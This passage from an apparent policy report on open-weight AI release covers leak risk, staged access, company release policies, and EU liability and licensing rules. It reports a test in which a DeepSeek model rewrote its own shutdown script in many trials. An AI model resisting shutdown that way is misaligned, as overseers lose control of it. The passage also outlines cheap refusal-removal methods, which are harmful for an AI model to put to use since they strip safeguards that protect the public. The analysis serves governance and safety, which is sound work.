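A researcher who receives the weights takes on part of the developer's responsibility for keeping them from everyone else. The agreement should name who may use the weights and which machines will store them. If the model could help with serious attacks, those machines should encrypt the weights, record each copy and have no open connection to the internet.

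A ban on onward sharing has to cover derivatives too. A fine-tuned version contains nearly everything in the original, so a laboratory that posts its experimental version has in effect published the original. The laboratory can still publish its methods and measurements, unless these would help an attacker.

The researcher should report dangerous findings to the developer promptly and a suspected leak immediately, because a leak creates the same problem for defenders as a public release but gives them no advance notice. When the project ends, the researcher should delete the weights. In return, the agreement should guarantee the researcher's right to publish after a fixed period, even if the results embarrass the developer. Without that guarantee, developers could use safety terms to silence critics.

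The developer can make these terms easier to enforce. Tse and colleagues describe fingerprints, hidden signals in a model that help people trace its derivatives. If each recipient's copy carried a different fingerprint, the developer might be able to trace a leaked file to its source, although someone with enough skill and time can remove the signal. Researchers are also working on encryption that would let a model run only with an authorised key, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on a leading model.

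Almost all of these duties would be pointless paperwork for a modest translation model. But a university that holds a dangerous model should meet the same storage rules as a company, regardless of any legal exemptions for research, because a thief would get the same file from either.

### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose a developer gives the weights to *n* holders, and each has a probability *p* of leaking them. One holder keeps the file safe with probability 1 − *p*. If the holders are independent, all of them keep it safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

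*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Holders | Each leaks with probability 0.1% | Each leaks with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.99% |

Even a careful programme can fail if it has enough holders. To keep the total chance of a leak below 5%, each of 20 holders would need a leak probability of no more than about 0.26%. With 1,000 holders, the limit for each would be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000, and it is hard to believe that any ordinary research laboratory is that secure.

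The 1% is invented, and the true figure surely differs between holders. One careless holder can account for most of the risk. If 19 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the file and one more has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 12%. Without that last laboratory, it is about 2%. As a programme grows, it is also likely to admit less careful holders, so *p* may rise along with *n*.

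The assumption that leaks are independent is also doubtful. Twenty laboratories that use the same storage software might all leak the file through the same flaw. For a given *p*, correlated leaks lower the chance of at least one leak, so the formula may overstate the risk. But it counts holders rather than people, and a laboratory where 30 staff can copy the file may be less safe than one where three can. The formula also leaves out theft from the developer itself.

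Sharing the file with a few careful holders is fairly safe for a brief period but becomes much riskier if it continues. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, then 20 holders have a less than 1% chance of at least one leak over two weeks, an 18% chance over one year, and a 45% chance over three years.

The best-known case is LLaMA, Meta's first widely used family of language models. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files continued to circulate. The leak shows that an application form and a licence are poor protection for a file that many people want. However, one leak is not enough to estimate *p*, and the models were weak by today's standards.

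When assessing the worst that could happen, a developer should treat a gated download open to thousands of people as a public release. If a model is too dangerous to release publicly, an online form doesn't make it safe to distribute. The gate still slows casual abusers until the model leaks, and it gives the developer a list of people to warn if somebody finds a flaw.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai took several of these steps with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, it announced the model and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through its API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

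Z.ai had a good reason for caution, since its GLM-5.3 model card says that hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected as it scaled up the later phase of training. But Z.ai, which made the release decision itself, announced the length of the delay before the tests were complete, so it is hard to know what result, if any, would have stopped the release.

The delay also did not cover the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of Flash while still withholding those of the full model. If Flash has much of the same hacking ability, the delay protected defenders less than it appeared to. A hold should cover closely related models until tests show that they are less dangerous.

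After the release, the weights spread quickly. The model's Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 quantized versions. The number of people who have the file is probably smaller, since one organisation can download it many times, but it is still far too large for a list of trusted holders to cover. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or changed the model.

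### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek went further in a written policy, publishing a 12-page summary on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model needs one approval for the company's website and API and another for open weights. In an earlier test by Concordia AI, the other organisation behind Z.ai's framework, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and 12% with them. An approval based on the filtered service would therefore have missed most of that behaviour.

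DeepSeek's levels depend on how a new model compares with existing ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company assigns a separate level for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore face strict conditions because of one dangerous skill.

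At level L1, a model is weaker than the best open-weight model in the relevant field, and DeepSeek can publish it after the usual safety assessment. At L2, it matches or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must then analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, the outcomes it regards as unacceptable, reduce the risks, consider a phased rollout and get approval from its ethics committee. At L3, the model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis finds a sufficient safety margin below the red lines and the company documents it. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

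刘 reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from the company's management and from teams such as security, law, policy and product, and they can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams testing models must be independent of those managing releases. This is better than letting the release team test the models itself, but all permanent committee members still work for DeepSeek.

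DeepSeek leaves much to the committee's judgement. It sets no numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin, but it promises that each model card will state the risks it assessed and its reasons for release. Outsiders will know that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient, but may not know how wide it was. A model's level could also depend on the choice of test. GLM-5.3 beat leading closed models at finding known flaws but trailed them at building attacks, so it could fall into L2 or L3.

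Relative levels have the same weakness as a rising baseline. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A new model that scores 85 belongs in L3. If the best open model later reaches 90, another new model that scores 85 belongs in L1 and is exempt from the red-line analysis, although it is just as capable as the first.

DeepSeek also tests models without the filters that surround its own service, which is better than testing the service alone. This is less demanding than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, however, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. The policy also distinguishes between a model that is able to deceive people and one that is inclined to. That distinction is helpful for a hosted model, but less helpful once the weights are public, because anyone who modifies the model can make it inclined to deceive.

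### Thinking Machines and Meta

Thinking Machines has described the stages in more detail than the rules for moving between them. Selected defenders would first get hosted access to the model, then be able to fine-tune it. Vetted safety researchers could study the model's internals, and the public would get monitored access before the company considered releasing the weights. At each stage the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model held back at one stage could move forward later if defences improved.

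The company admits that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause the process or how to measure whether society is ready, though it has promised a more detailed framework. These questions are the hardest part of a staged release, and until the company settles them, it can describe almost any pace as following the evidence. It published this path two weeks after releasing Inkling's weights. It had justified that release by the model's small marginal risk, so it has not yet applied the full sequence to a model that might be dangerous.

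Meta uses both channels. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that this 816-billion-parameter model can run on Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktop computers. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning the model. An assessment of the release should therefore consider how easy Meta has made the weights to use and adapt, as well as their availability.

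According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. This would put part of the decision outside the teams that build the models. The review will help more if it happens before publication, because the board cannot get the weights back if it finds a fault afterwards.

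### Who gets through the door

Vetting tends to favour people the developer already knows. A famous university has a security office and a contact at the company, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have neither. The leak model makes this problem worse because it gives developers a reason to keep the number of holders small.

The fairest remedy is often to give more people hosted access, without giving anyone else the weights. Axios reports that, through Z.ai's programme for open-source maintainers, maintainers can have a GLM model scan their public code for flaws, so volunteers can benefit without handling the weights or needing a secure laboratory. Where researchers need the model's internals, a developer or public institute could provide secure machines so that applicants from poorer universities don't have to buy their own.

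Selection of researchers should depend on their project and security arrangements, with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. An outside body would judge applications better than the developer, which would be choosing its own examiners. These rules don't help a business that wants its own copy of the model so that no supplier can cut it off. The developer should have to show that the danger justifies withholding that copy.

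### Whether a short delay is worth having

Two weeks is very little time to repair the world's software. A web browser gets about two updates in that time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the concern does not depend on who raised it.

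*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing American and British government tests of Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. This is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, though, because in Z.ai's own tests GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark and Kimi K3 scored only 32.2%.

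A short delay is still useful if the developer might change its mind. Partners may discover an ability that the company's own tests missed, or report flaws that need repair before attackers get the same tool. The developer should say beforehand which findings would extend the delay, and should end it once specific conditions are met, such as completing a worst-case evaluation and fixing the most serious flaws. It should also set a deadline for publishing its decision, so that the delay does not become permanent through neglect. Thinking Machines fairly warns that if the stages are slow, defenders would be learning about models that are already out of date.

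Public release of a model that could help someone cause a pandemic might have to be delayed for years, and giving researchers copies is riskiest when the delay is that long. Twenty holders would probably keep a file safe for two weeks, but if each has a 1% chance a year of losing it, there is a 45% chance that at least one will do so within three years. Most researchers who need such a model should therefore use it where it is stored, and the few who cannot should have to renew their permission each year.

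## Duties of those who modify, host and deploy released models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people it has never met can modify, host and deploy the model, and the developer may never hear about it. Suppose a company publishes a model like Inkling. An anonymous user trains away its refusals and posts the altered version on a download platform. A cloud company runs the model for paying customers, and a software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants.

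*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) divides 15 safety measures among developers, modifiers, hosts and product builders. To combat sexual images made without consent, for example, developers can screen their training data, modifiers can add filters, hosts can act against models built for the purpose, and product builders can detect such images and let users report them. The paper also separates reckless use from deliberate misuse. Most duties on modifiers and deployers work mainly against reckless use, because a company with customers and a reputation will usually follow a clear rule, but somebody who removes safeguards to commit a crime will not.

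### Two meanings of "high-risk"

People use "high-risk" in different senses for the altered model and the hiring tool. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the term mostly describes what a system is used for, and the listed uses include hiring and assessing creditworthiness. A tool that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if its model refuses every dangerous request.

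The Act calls the danger from a very capable general-purpose model "systemic risk", and the term applies to the model itself. "High-risk" depends on use, so a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack is not high-risk in this legal sense unless somebody puts it to a listed use. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it can be different companies, each with its own obligations. The Act therefore has separate rules for shifting duties when somebody changes a model and when somebody changes a system's purpose.

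### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the legal provider of a new one. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2025) said this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

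A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier whose compute exceeds the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models.

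The one-third compute threshold is a high bar. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so by the usual estimate of training compute, the test comes down to comparing token counts. Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to fine-tune it on 15 trillion to reach the threshold.

| Further training of Inkling | Tokens | Operations | Share of the one-third threshold |
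|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, each used three times | 1.5 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00001% |
| A run as long as the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack | 300 million | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% |
| The threshold | 15 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

The first row is a hypothetical attack on ordinary refusal training, which Tse and colleagues say a small number of harmful examples can undo. The second is a long attack of the kind researchers use against much stronger defences, and it would still have to be 50,000 times longer to reach the threshold. At the price per operation implied by the earlier $200 estimate for that attack, computing would cost about $1,200 for the 300-million-token run and $60 million for a run at the threshold. Inkling's size would raise both figures in practice, but not the ratio between them. A modifier can also remove refusals with hardly any training, by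 deleting the direction in the model's internal activity that produces them.

The same test can cover harmless work. Suppose a research group takes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, and trains it on another 1.1 trillion tokens of text in Nordic languages. This passes the one-third mark, so the group becomes a provider. If it publishes the result under a free and open licence, it is exempt from some of the paperwork but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its new training data.

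The Commission chose a compute threshold because a large change usually takes a lot of training, and made it relative to treat big and small models alike. It admits that few modifications currently qualify and describes the test as "primarily forward-looking". The threshold is only indicative. *Technology's Legal Edge*, a blog by lawyers at DLA Piper, interprets the test as case by case, so the Commission could still decide that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk.

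A modifier could reasonably argue that removing safeguards does not change the model's risk, because the guidelines do not let a developer avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to those safeguards. The anonymous user in the example may also fall outside the Act, which covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. That can include free distribution but may not include a hobbyist's upload.

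A better trigger for modifiers' duties would be what the modification does. Modifiers know what data they used and what they were trying to achieve, though they may not know that harmless training has weakened the model's refusals. Anyone who publishes a derivative of a model already found dangerous should have to name the original, describe the changes and repeat a short standard test of refusals and dangerous abilities. The platform could run the test free for small groups. Deliberately publishing a version without safeguards should require the same justification as releasing the original without them. For weak models, naming the original and describing the changes would be enough.

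### What gets lost between versions

Modifiers would improve on current practice just by naming the original model. Developers often attach terms to a model, such as a ban on surveillance or military use. A fine-tuned model automatically keeps the original's abilities, but the terms stay visible only if each modifier restates them.

People who modify open-weight models often don't pass on visible evidence of the original's ethical restrictions. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used data on 2.1 million Hugging Face model pages, collected in October 2025, to trace about a million links between models and their derivatives. It followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models that carried ethical restrictions. Visible evidence of the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps of modification, leaving about an eighth after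 four steps.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied to a model, or that it had no restrictions. An outsider could do so for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose somewhat over the next few steps but fell to 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because from there on at least 80% of models cannot be audited.

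The information lost in the early steps probably matters more. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models derived two or more times account for only 7% of downloads, so few users are near the seventh step. A rule that preserved information through the first two steps would help most users.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and found that licences drift from restrictive commercial terms toward permissive or share-alike terms. It also found that model cards, the pages that describe a model and its limits, get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 35.5% of transitions from model to application, developers drop restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms.

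Permissive licence labels are unreliable too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the full licence text with only 4.2% of models labelled as permissive, compared with 91.9% of applications. Ordinary software does better partly because programs list their dependencies in machine-readable form. Xu and colleagues traced licences through Python packages and found that strictness fell over the first two steps, then levelled off.

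The original documentation is often sparse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card and 75.2% included some safety information, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Many cards included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but no description of how it had been tested. More popular models were no better documented.

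Terms that survive may be hard to enforce. Licences rest on copyright, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. Chae and colleagues add that common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant such broad rights that a separate usage policy may have no legal force alongside them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports that, as of December 2024, no model developer was known to have gone to court over responsible-use terms, even where misuse was clear.

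Licences influence companies, which tend to comply because a lawsuit would be expensive, but they have almost no effect on criminals. A derivative model's page is therefore more useful for safety if it names the parent model and states whether the safeguards still work than if it repeats a list of forbidden uses. An honest firm could then avoid choosing an altered version by mistake.

### What a download platform can do

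A download platform can see who uploaded a file, what they wrote about it and how many times it was downloaded, but not what people do with it afterward. The platform can add warnings, limit access, remove the file and ask users to identify themselves. Under the EU guidelines, when a company uploads its model to somebody else's repository, the company is the provider rather than the repository.

Platforms already moderate models, though not always openly. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. The company redacted the record of the removal request until journalists covered the research, then restored part of it and said the request had come from a rights holder. Any duty to remove dangerous models should come with published reasons and a right of appeal, or governments and companies could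 use it to suppress models they dislike.

Better record-keeping is the easiest improvement. Xu and colleagues simulated ways for a platform to fill in missing licence information. Copying the terms of earlier models extended the seven-step horizon only when the platform dealt with at least half of the unlabelled models, and did so reliably only when it dealt with nearly all of them. In many model families the first model has no stated terms, so there is nothing to copy. When the simulated platform also required every model to have definite terms, with restrictive ones as the default, the horizon averaged 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 steps at 75%.

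*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have their training datasets declared in the site's own data fields. It recommends that platforms display the licences of a model's sources and warn users when those licences conflict. Platforms could also require uploaders to declare a model's parent and its safety tests, and none of these changes needs new science.

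Declarations can be dishonest, so a platform should also check them. Tse and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's parent from its weights, but skilled people can defeat these methods, as well as the fingerprints used to trace leaks. If an unlabelled upload closely resembles a dangerous model, the platform could hold the file until someone has tested it, much as a video site checks uploads for known copyrighted material.

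Identity checks are most useful for people who upload derivatives of dangerous models, because there are far fewer uploaders than downloaders and one harmful upload can reach thousands of people. Checking everyone who downloads a translation model would waste time and collect a lot of personal data. The EU guidelines let developers verify users without losing the Act's exemptions for open-source models, as long as the checks are reasonable and do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin.

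Speed matters more for takedowns. People downloaded GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face roughly 13,700 times a day over one month. If an altered version drew 1% of that traffic, it would be downloaded about 410 times before a platform that took three days removed it, and about six times if the platform removed it within an hour. Someone could still post one of those six copies elsewhere.

Platforms could share lists of removed files so that each doesn't have to find the same model itself. The simplest method is to identify each file by its hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents. But changing a single weight or quantizing the model changes the hash, so the altered copy no longer matches the list. Comparing the weights themselves would catch more copies but take more computation. Neither method would stop sharing through private messages or BitTorrent, where there is no platform to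 notify.

Takedowns are still worthwhile for some models because casual abusers often give up when a search fails. Platforms don't need to remove all of the thousands of models with disabled safeguards that Casper and colleagues counted, since many are too weak to matter and researchers use some to study attacks. Platforms should concentrate on derivatives of models whose dangerous abilities exceed those of other models people can already download.

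Incident reports would help platforms decide which models need attention. A useful report would state the exact model version, what happened and whether the safeguards had been altered. Platforms could pass it to the original developer, other hosts and a public institute, which might notice that several seemingly separate cases involved the same derivative. The most serious reports should go first to the people who can repair the damage, since publicly describing a working attack would also draw attention to the model.

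### Companies that run models for customers

A company that runs a model on its own computers has much more control over how the model is used than a download site does. It knows who pays, can filter requests and answers, and can close accounts. Srikumar and colleagues point out that such a host can monitor use much as an application developer can. It should therefore have duties close to those of a developer of closed models, at least for models with dangerous abilities. These would include checking customers' identities, watching for patterns of serious misuse and refusing to run altered versions that it has reason to think are dangerous.

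A company's duties should depend on what it can see. A service that receives each question and returns each answer can inspect both. A company that rents out bare machines may know only the customer's name and how much computing they used. Forcing it to read everything would destroy the privacy that leads hospitals and banks to run their own models. It could instead check identities for very large rentals and act on specific reports.

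When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, the European Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer counts as the modifier. A host that keeps the altered weights on its machines can test them before putting them into use, so requiring it to do so is reasonable even if the customer chose the training data.

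These controls work best for the largest models, because many people who want to misuse them would have to rent access from a host. If a smaller model reached similar ability, or hardware became cheaper, those people could run a model themselves without supervision. Some would also evade the checks by using false identities or resold accounts. Checks are still worth requiring because they can slow misuse and make it easier to trace for a while, but they don't justify approving a dangerous release.

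### From a general model to a hiring tool

The firm that builds the hiring tool knows who uses it, which decisions it affects and what happens when it is wrong. Nobody earlier in the chain could know these things. The firm can restrict the tool to its intended task, add filters and require a person to review each decision. The EU AI Act treats the firm as the provider of a high-risk system because it sells the tool under its own name. The Act calls an employer that uses the tool a deployer and gives it lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning someone to oversee the system.

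Article 25 applies when a company starts with a finished system. As adopted in 2024, it makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if the company puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a recruiter who buys a general office chatbot and turns it into a tool for rejecting applicants meets the third condition and takes on the provider's duties.

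No compute test applies here. The recruiter might change only the chatbot's written instructions. The original provider is no longer responsible as the provider of that system, but it generally has to cooperate and supply the information the new provider needs. The original provider can avoid handing over documentation by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

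Under Article 25, changing a model's purpose can transfer the full set of duties even if the weights stay the same, while fine-tuning a model to remove every refusal usually transfers none. This suits the article's aim of protecting people such as job applicants and borrowers from bad decisions, because the risk to them comes from how the model is used. But the article does little about weapons or hacking, so a regulator should not count compliance with it as evidence that a modified model is safe in those ways.

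The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for hiring, credit and the other uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

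A firm building on open weights may struggle to get the information it needs, because developers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to give it technical documentation. They must, however, publish basic information about using the model. A firm building a high-risk system, such as one used for hiring, could therefore have to document that system without a right to see how the developer tested the model. It may have to test the model itself or choose a better documented one.

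The firm should also check whether the licence excludes the EU market. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded that market and the firm still builds the model into a product sold there, the Commission considers the firm the provider of both the model and the system. A small software company that overlooks such a clause could take on duties meant for the developer.

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that the developer may not have promised to compensate a business that runs its own copy of a model if the model produces harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory answers. The business also takes over security, monitoring and access control. Cooley recommends tracing where modified weights came from before using them. The business should test the exact version it uses, record which version that is and have someone watch for the developer's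 warnings, because nobody else can install corrections on its copy.

### Whether the developer should answer for a modifier's misuse

Suppose a criminal uses the version without refusals to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues. The modifier is anonymous and the criminal is abroad. The developer is the only party with a known address and enough money to pay. Tse and colleagues leave open who should be responsible in such a case.

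Developers can fairly object to paying for everything that follows a release, because they cannot supervise modifiers and usually earn nothing from people who download a free model. In a December 2023 policy brief, summarised in Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Stanford researchers regarded liability for downstream harm as especially problematic for open developers. An open developer could reduce its legal exposure only by not publishing, whereas a closed one can monitor its customers. The researchers also judged the evidence of added risk from open models to be limited, a view that was more convincing before the hacking results of 2026.

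The case for holding developers of open-weight models responsible starts from the fact that any developer now knows somebody will remove its model's refusals, probably within days and at very little cost. The developer is also the only party that could have tested for this or left dangerous material out of training. If it pays for none of the harm from misuse, it has less reason to spend money on either.

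The European Commission's guidelines give this argument some indirect support. They shift duties to those who make large modifications partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such changes will alter systemic risk. A fine-tune at 0.002% of the threshold is easy to foresee, so by the same reasoning the original developer should cover it in its own risk assessment. However, the guidelines concern regulatory duties and do not settle who would have to compensate the hospital.

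A sensible compromise is to hold developers responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions, and not for every crime committed with their models. American courts sometimes describe a reasonable precaution with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Adapted to a precaution that lowers the chance of harm without removing it, the formula becomes

*B < (p₀ − p₁) × L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p₀* and *p₁* are the chances of harm without it and with it, and *L* is the size of the loss. If $2 million of worst-case testing and data filtering would cut the chance of a $10 billion loss from 0.1% to 0.05%, the expected saving is $5 million and the developer should have spent the money. The probabilities are invented, and a court would have great trouble estimating them. A published standard for testing would give developers and judges something firmer to work from.

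The hospital would also have to show that the precaution would have made a difference. If the criminal could have used an equally capable model that was already online, the developer's carelessness may not have caused the attack. This requirement is a serious obstacle for victims, and it grows as more models become available. It is fair to a developer whose model added nothing to what was already available, but a developer that released first should not avoid liability because others later caught up.

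The same standard can apply to those who modify, host and deploy the model. A modifier who knowingly publishes a dangerous version should be held responsible for that choice, even if the developer was also careless. So should a host that ignored a credible warning, and the hiring firm if it never properly tested its product. None of them should avoid responsibility just by blaming the others, since one attack can involve several separate failures.

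Lawsuits work poorly for the largest harms. No developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a company that would go bankrupt after a $1 billion judgment has little extra reason to prevent a $100 billion loss. For a model that might cause harm on that scale, a regulator has to check the precautions before release.

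## What the law requires in the European Union, the United States and China

The European Union (EU), the United States and China all let a developer publish an ordinary open-weight model without first showing a regulator that it is safe. The EU comes closest to requiring this, because developers of the models trained with the most computing power must test for serious dangers and reduce them. The US federal government has no binding rule on releases, but the main state laws require large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. China has drafted an export licence requirement for its largest models but intends to grant licences almost automatically when a company publishes the weights.

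### The EU's basic duties

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that supplies one in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested a simpler test, under which a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. By the usual estimate, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, so the category includes many models that few people consider dangerous.

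A provider has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two but, as Cooley points out, must still meet the copyright and training-data duties.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer can't charge for it. The Commission's guidelines disqualify licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those with special terms for very large companies. Meta's Llama 3 licence would fail this test because it made companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for separate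 permission.

These conditions fit badly with staged release. A company that supplies weights only to approved customers, under a licence that forbids sharing them, has to prepare documentation that it could skip if it released the same weights to everyone. This is reasonable for a modest model, since outsiders can examine public weights for themselves, but it slightly penalises the more cautious choice when a model's dangers are uncertain.

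### When the EU exemption ends

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

Thinking Machines' Inkling, trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, is just over the threshold. Its developer could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that Inkling does not match or exceed the most advanced models, as the Act's category requires, since it trailed GLM-5.2 on several public tests. Evidence that Inkling refuses harmful requests would not help the developer's case.

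The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. It can consider benchmark results, the number of parameters and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This threshold is the closest the Act comes to measuring reach, but it works better for hosted services than for downloads, because nobody has to register to run a downloaded model.

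Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, which apply whether or not they publish the weights:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would
- assess systemic risks and reduce them
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion

After a public release, the fourth duty protects little, and the developer can report only the incidents it learns about. The first two duties therefore matter most for open-weight models, but the Act sets no level of risk at which a developer must keep the weights private.

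In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, more specific than the Act, to help companies comply. Companies that sign it must decide beforehand how much risk they will accept and must not go ahead if a model exceeds that level. When they test for misuse, they must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. For an open-weight model, this should include fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties but can show this in another way.

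The code also exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable model is already available for download. This makes sense as protection against theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than a free one. But as open models improve, developers can stop guarding models that they would once have had to protect, even though they are as capable as before.

### Research and enforcement in the EU

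The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. A university can therefore train and study a model in its own laboratory without taking on any of these duties, however capable the model is.

Publishing the weights is harder to classify. Once anyone can use the file for business, the university may no longer be able to claim that the model serves only research. But the duties for general-purpose models apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and posting a free file may not count as one. A company founded by a professor to sell services around the same file would find it harder to argue that it is exempt. The main weakness of these distinctions is that none of them depends on how dangerous the model is.

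The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so a small open-weight developer could be fined a much larger share of its turnover than a large company.

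The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, the order would need to come before release. But the code of practice requires companies to give the Commission a full safety report only by the time they put the model on the market, so the report could arrive on the day the weights go online. A deadline one month earlier for models above the compute threshold that a developer plans to publish openly would add little burden and give officials time to object.

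### No federal release duty in the United States

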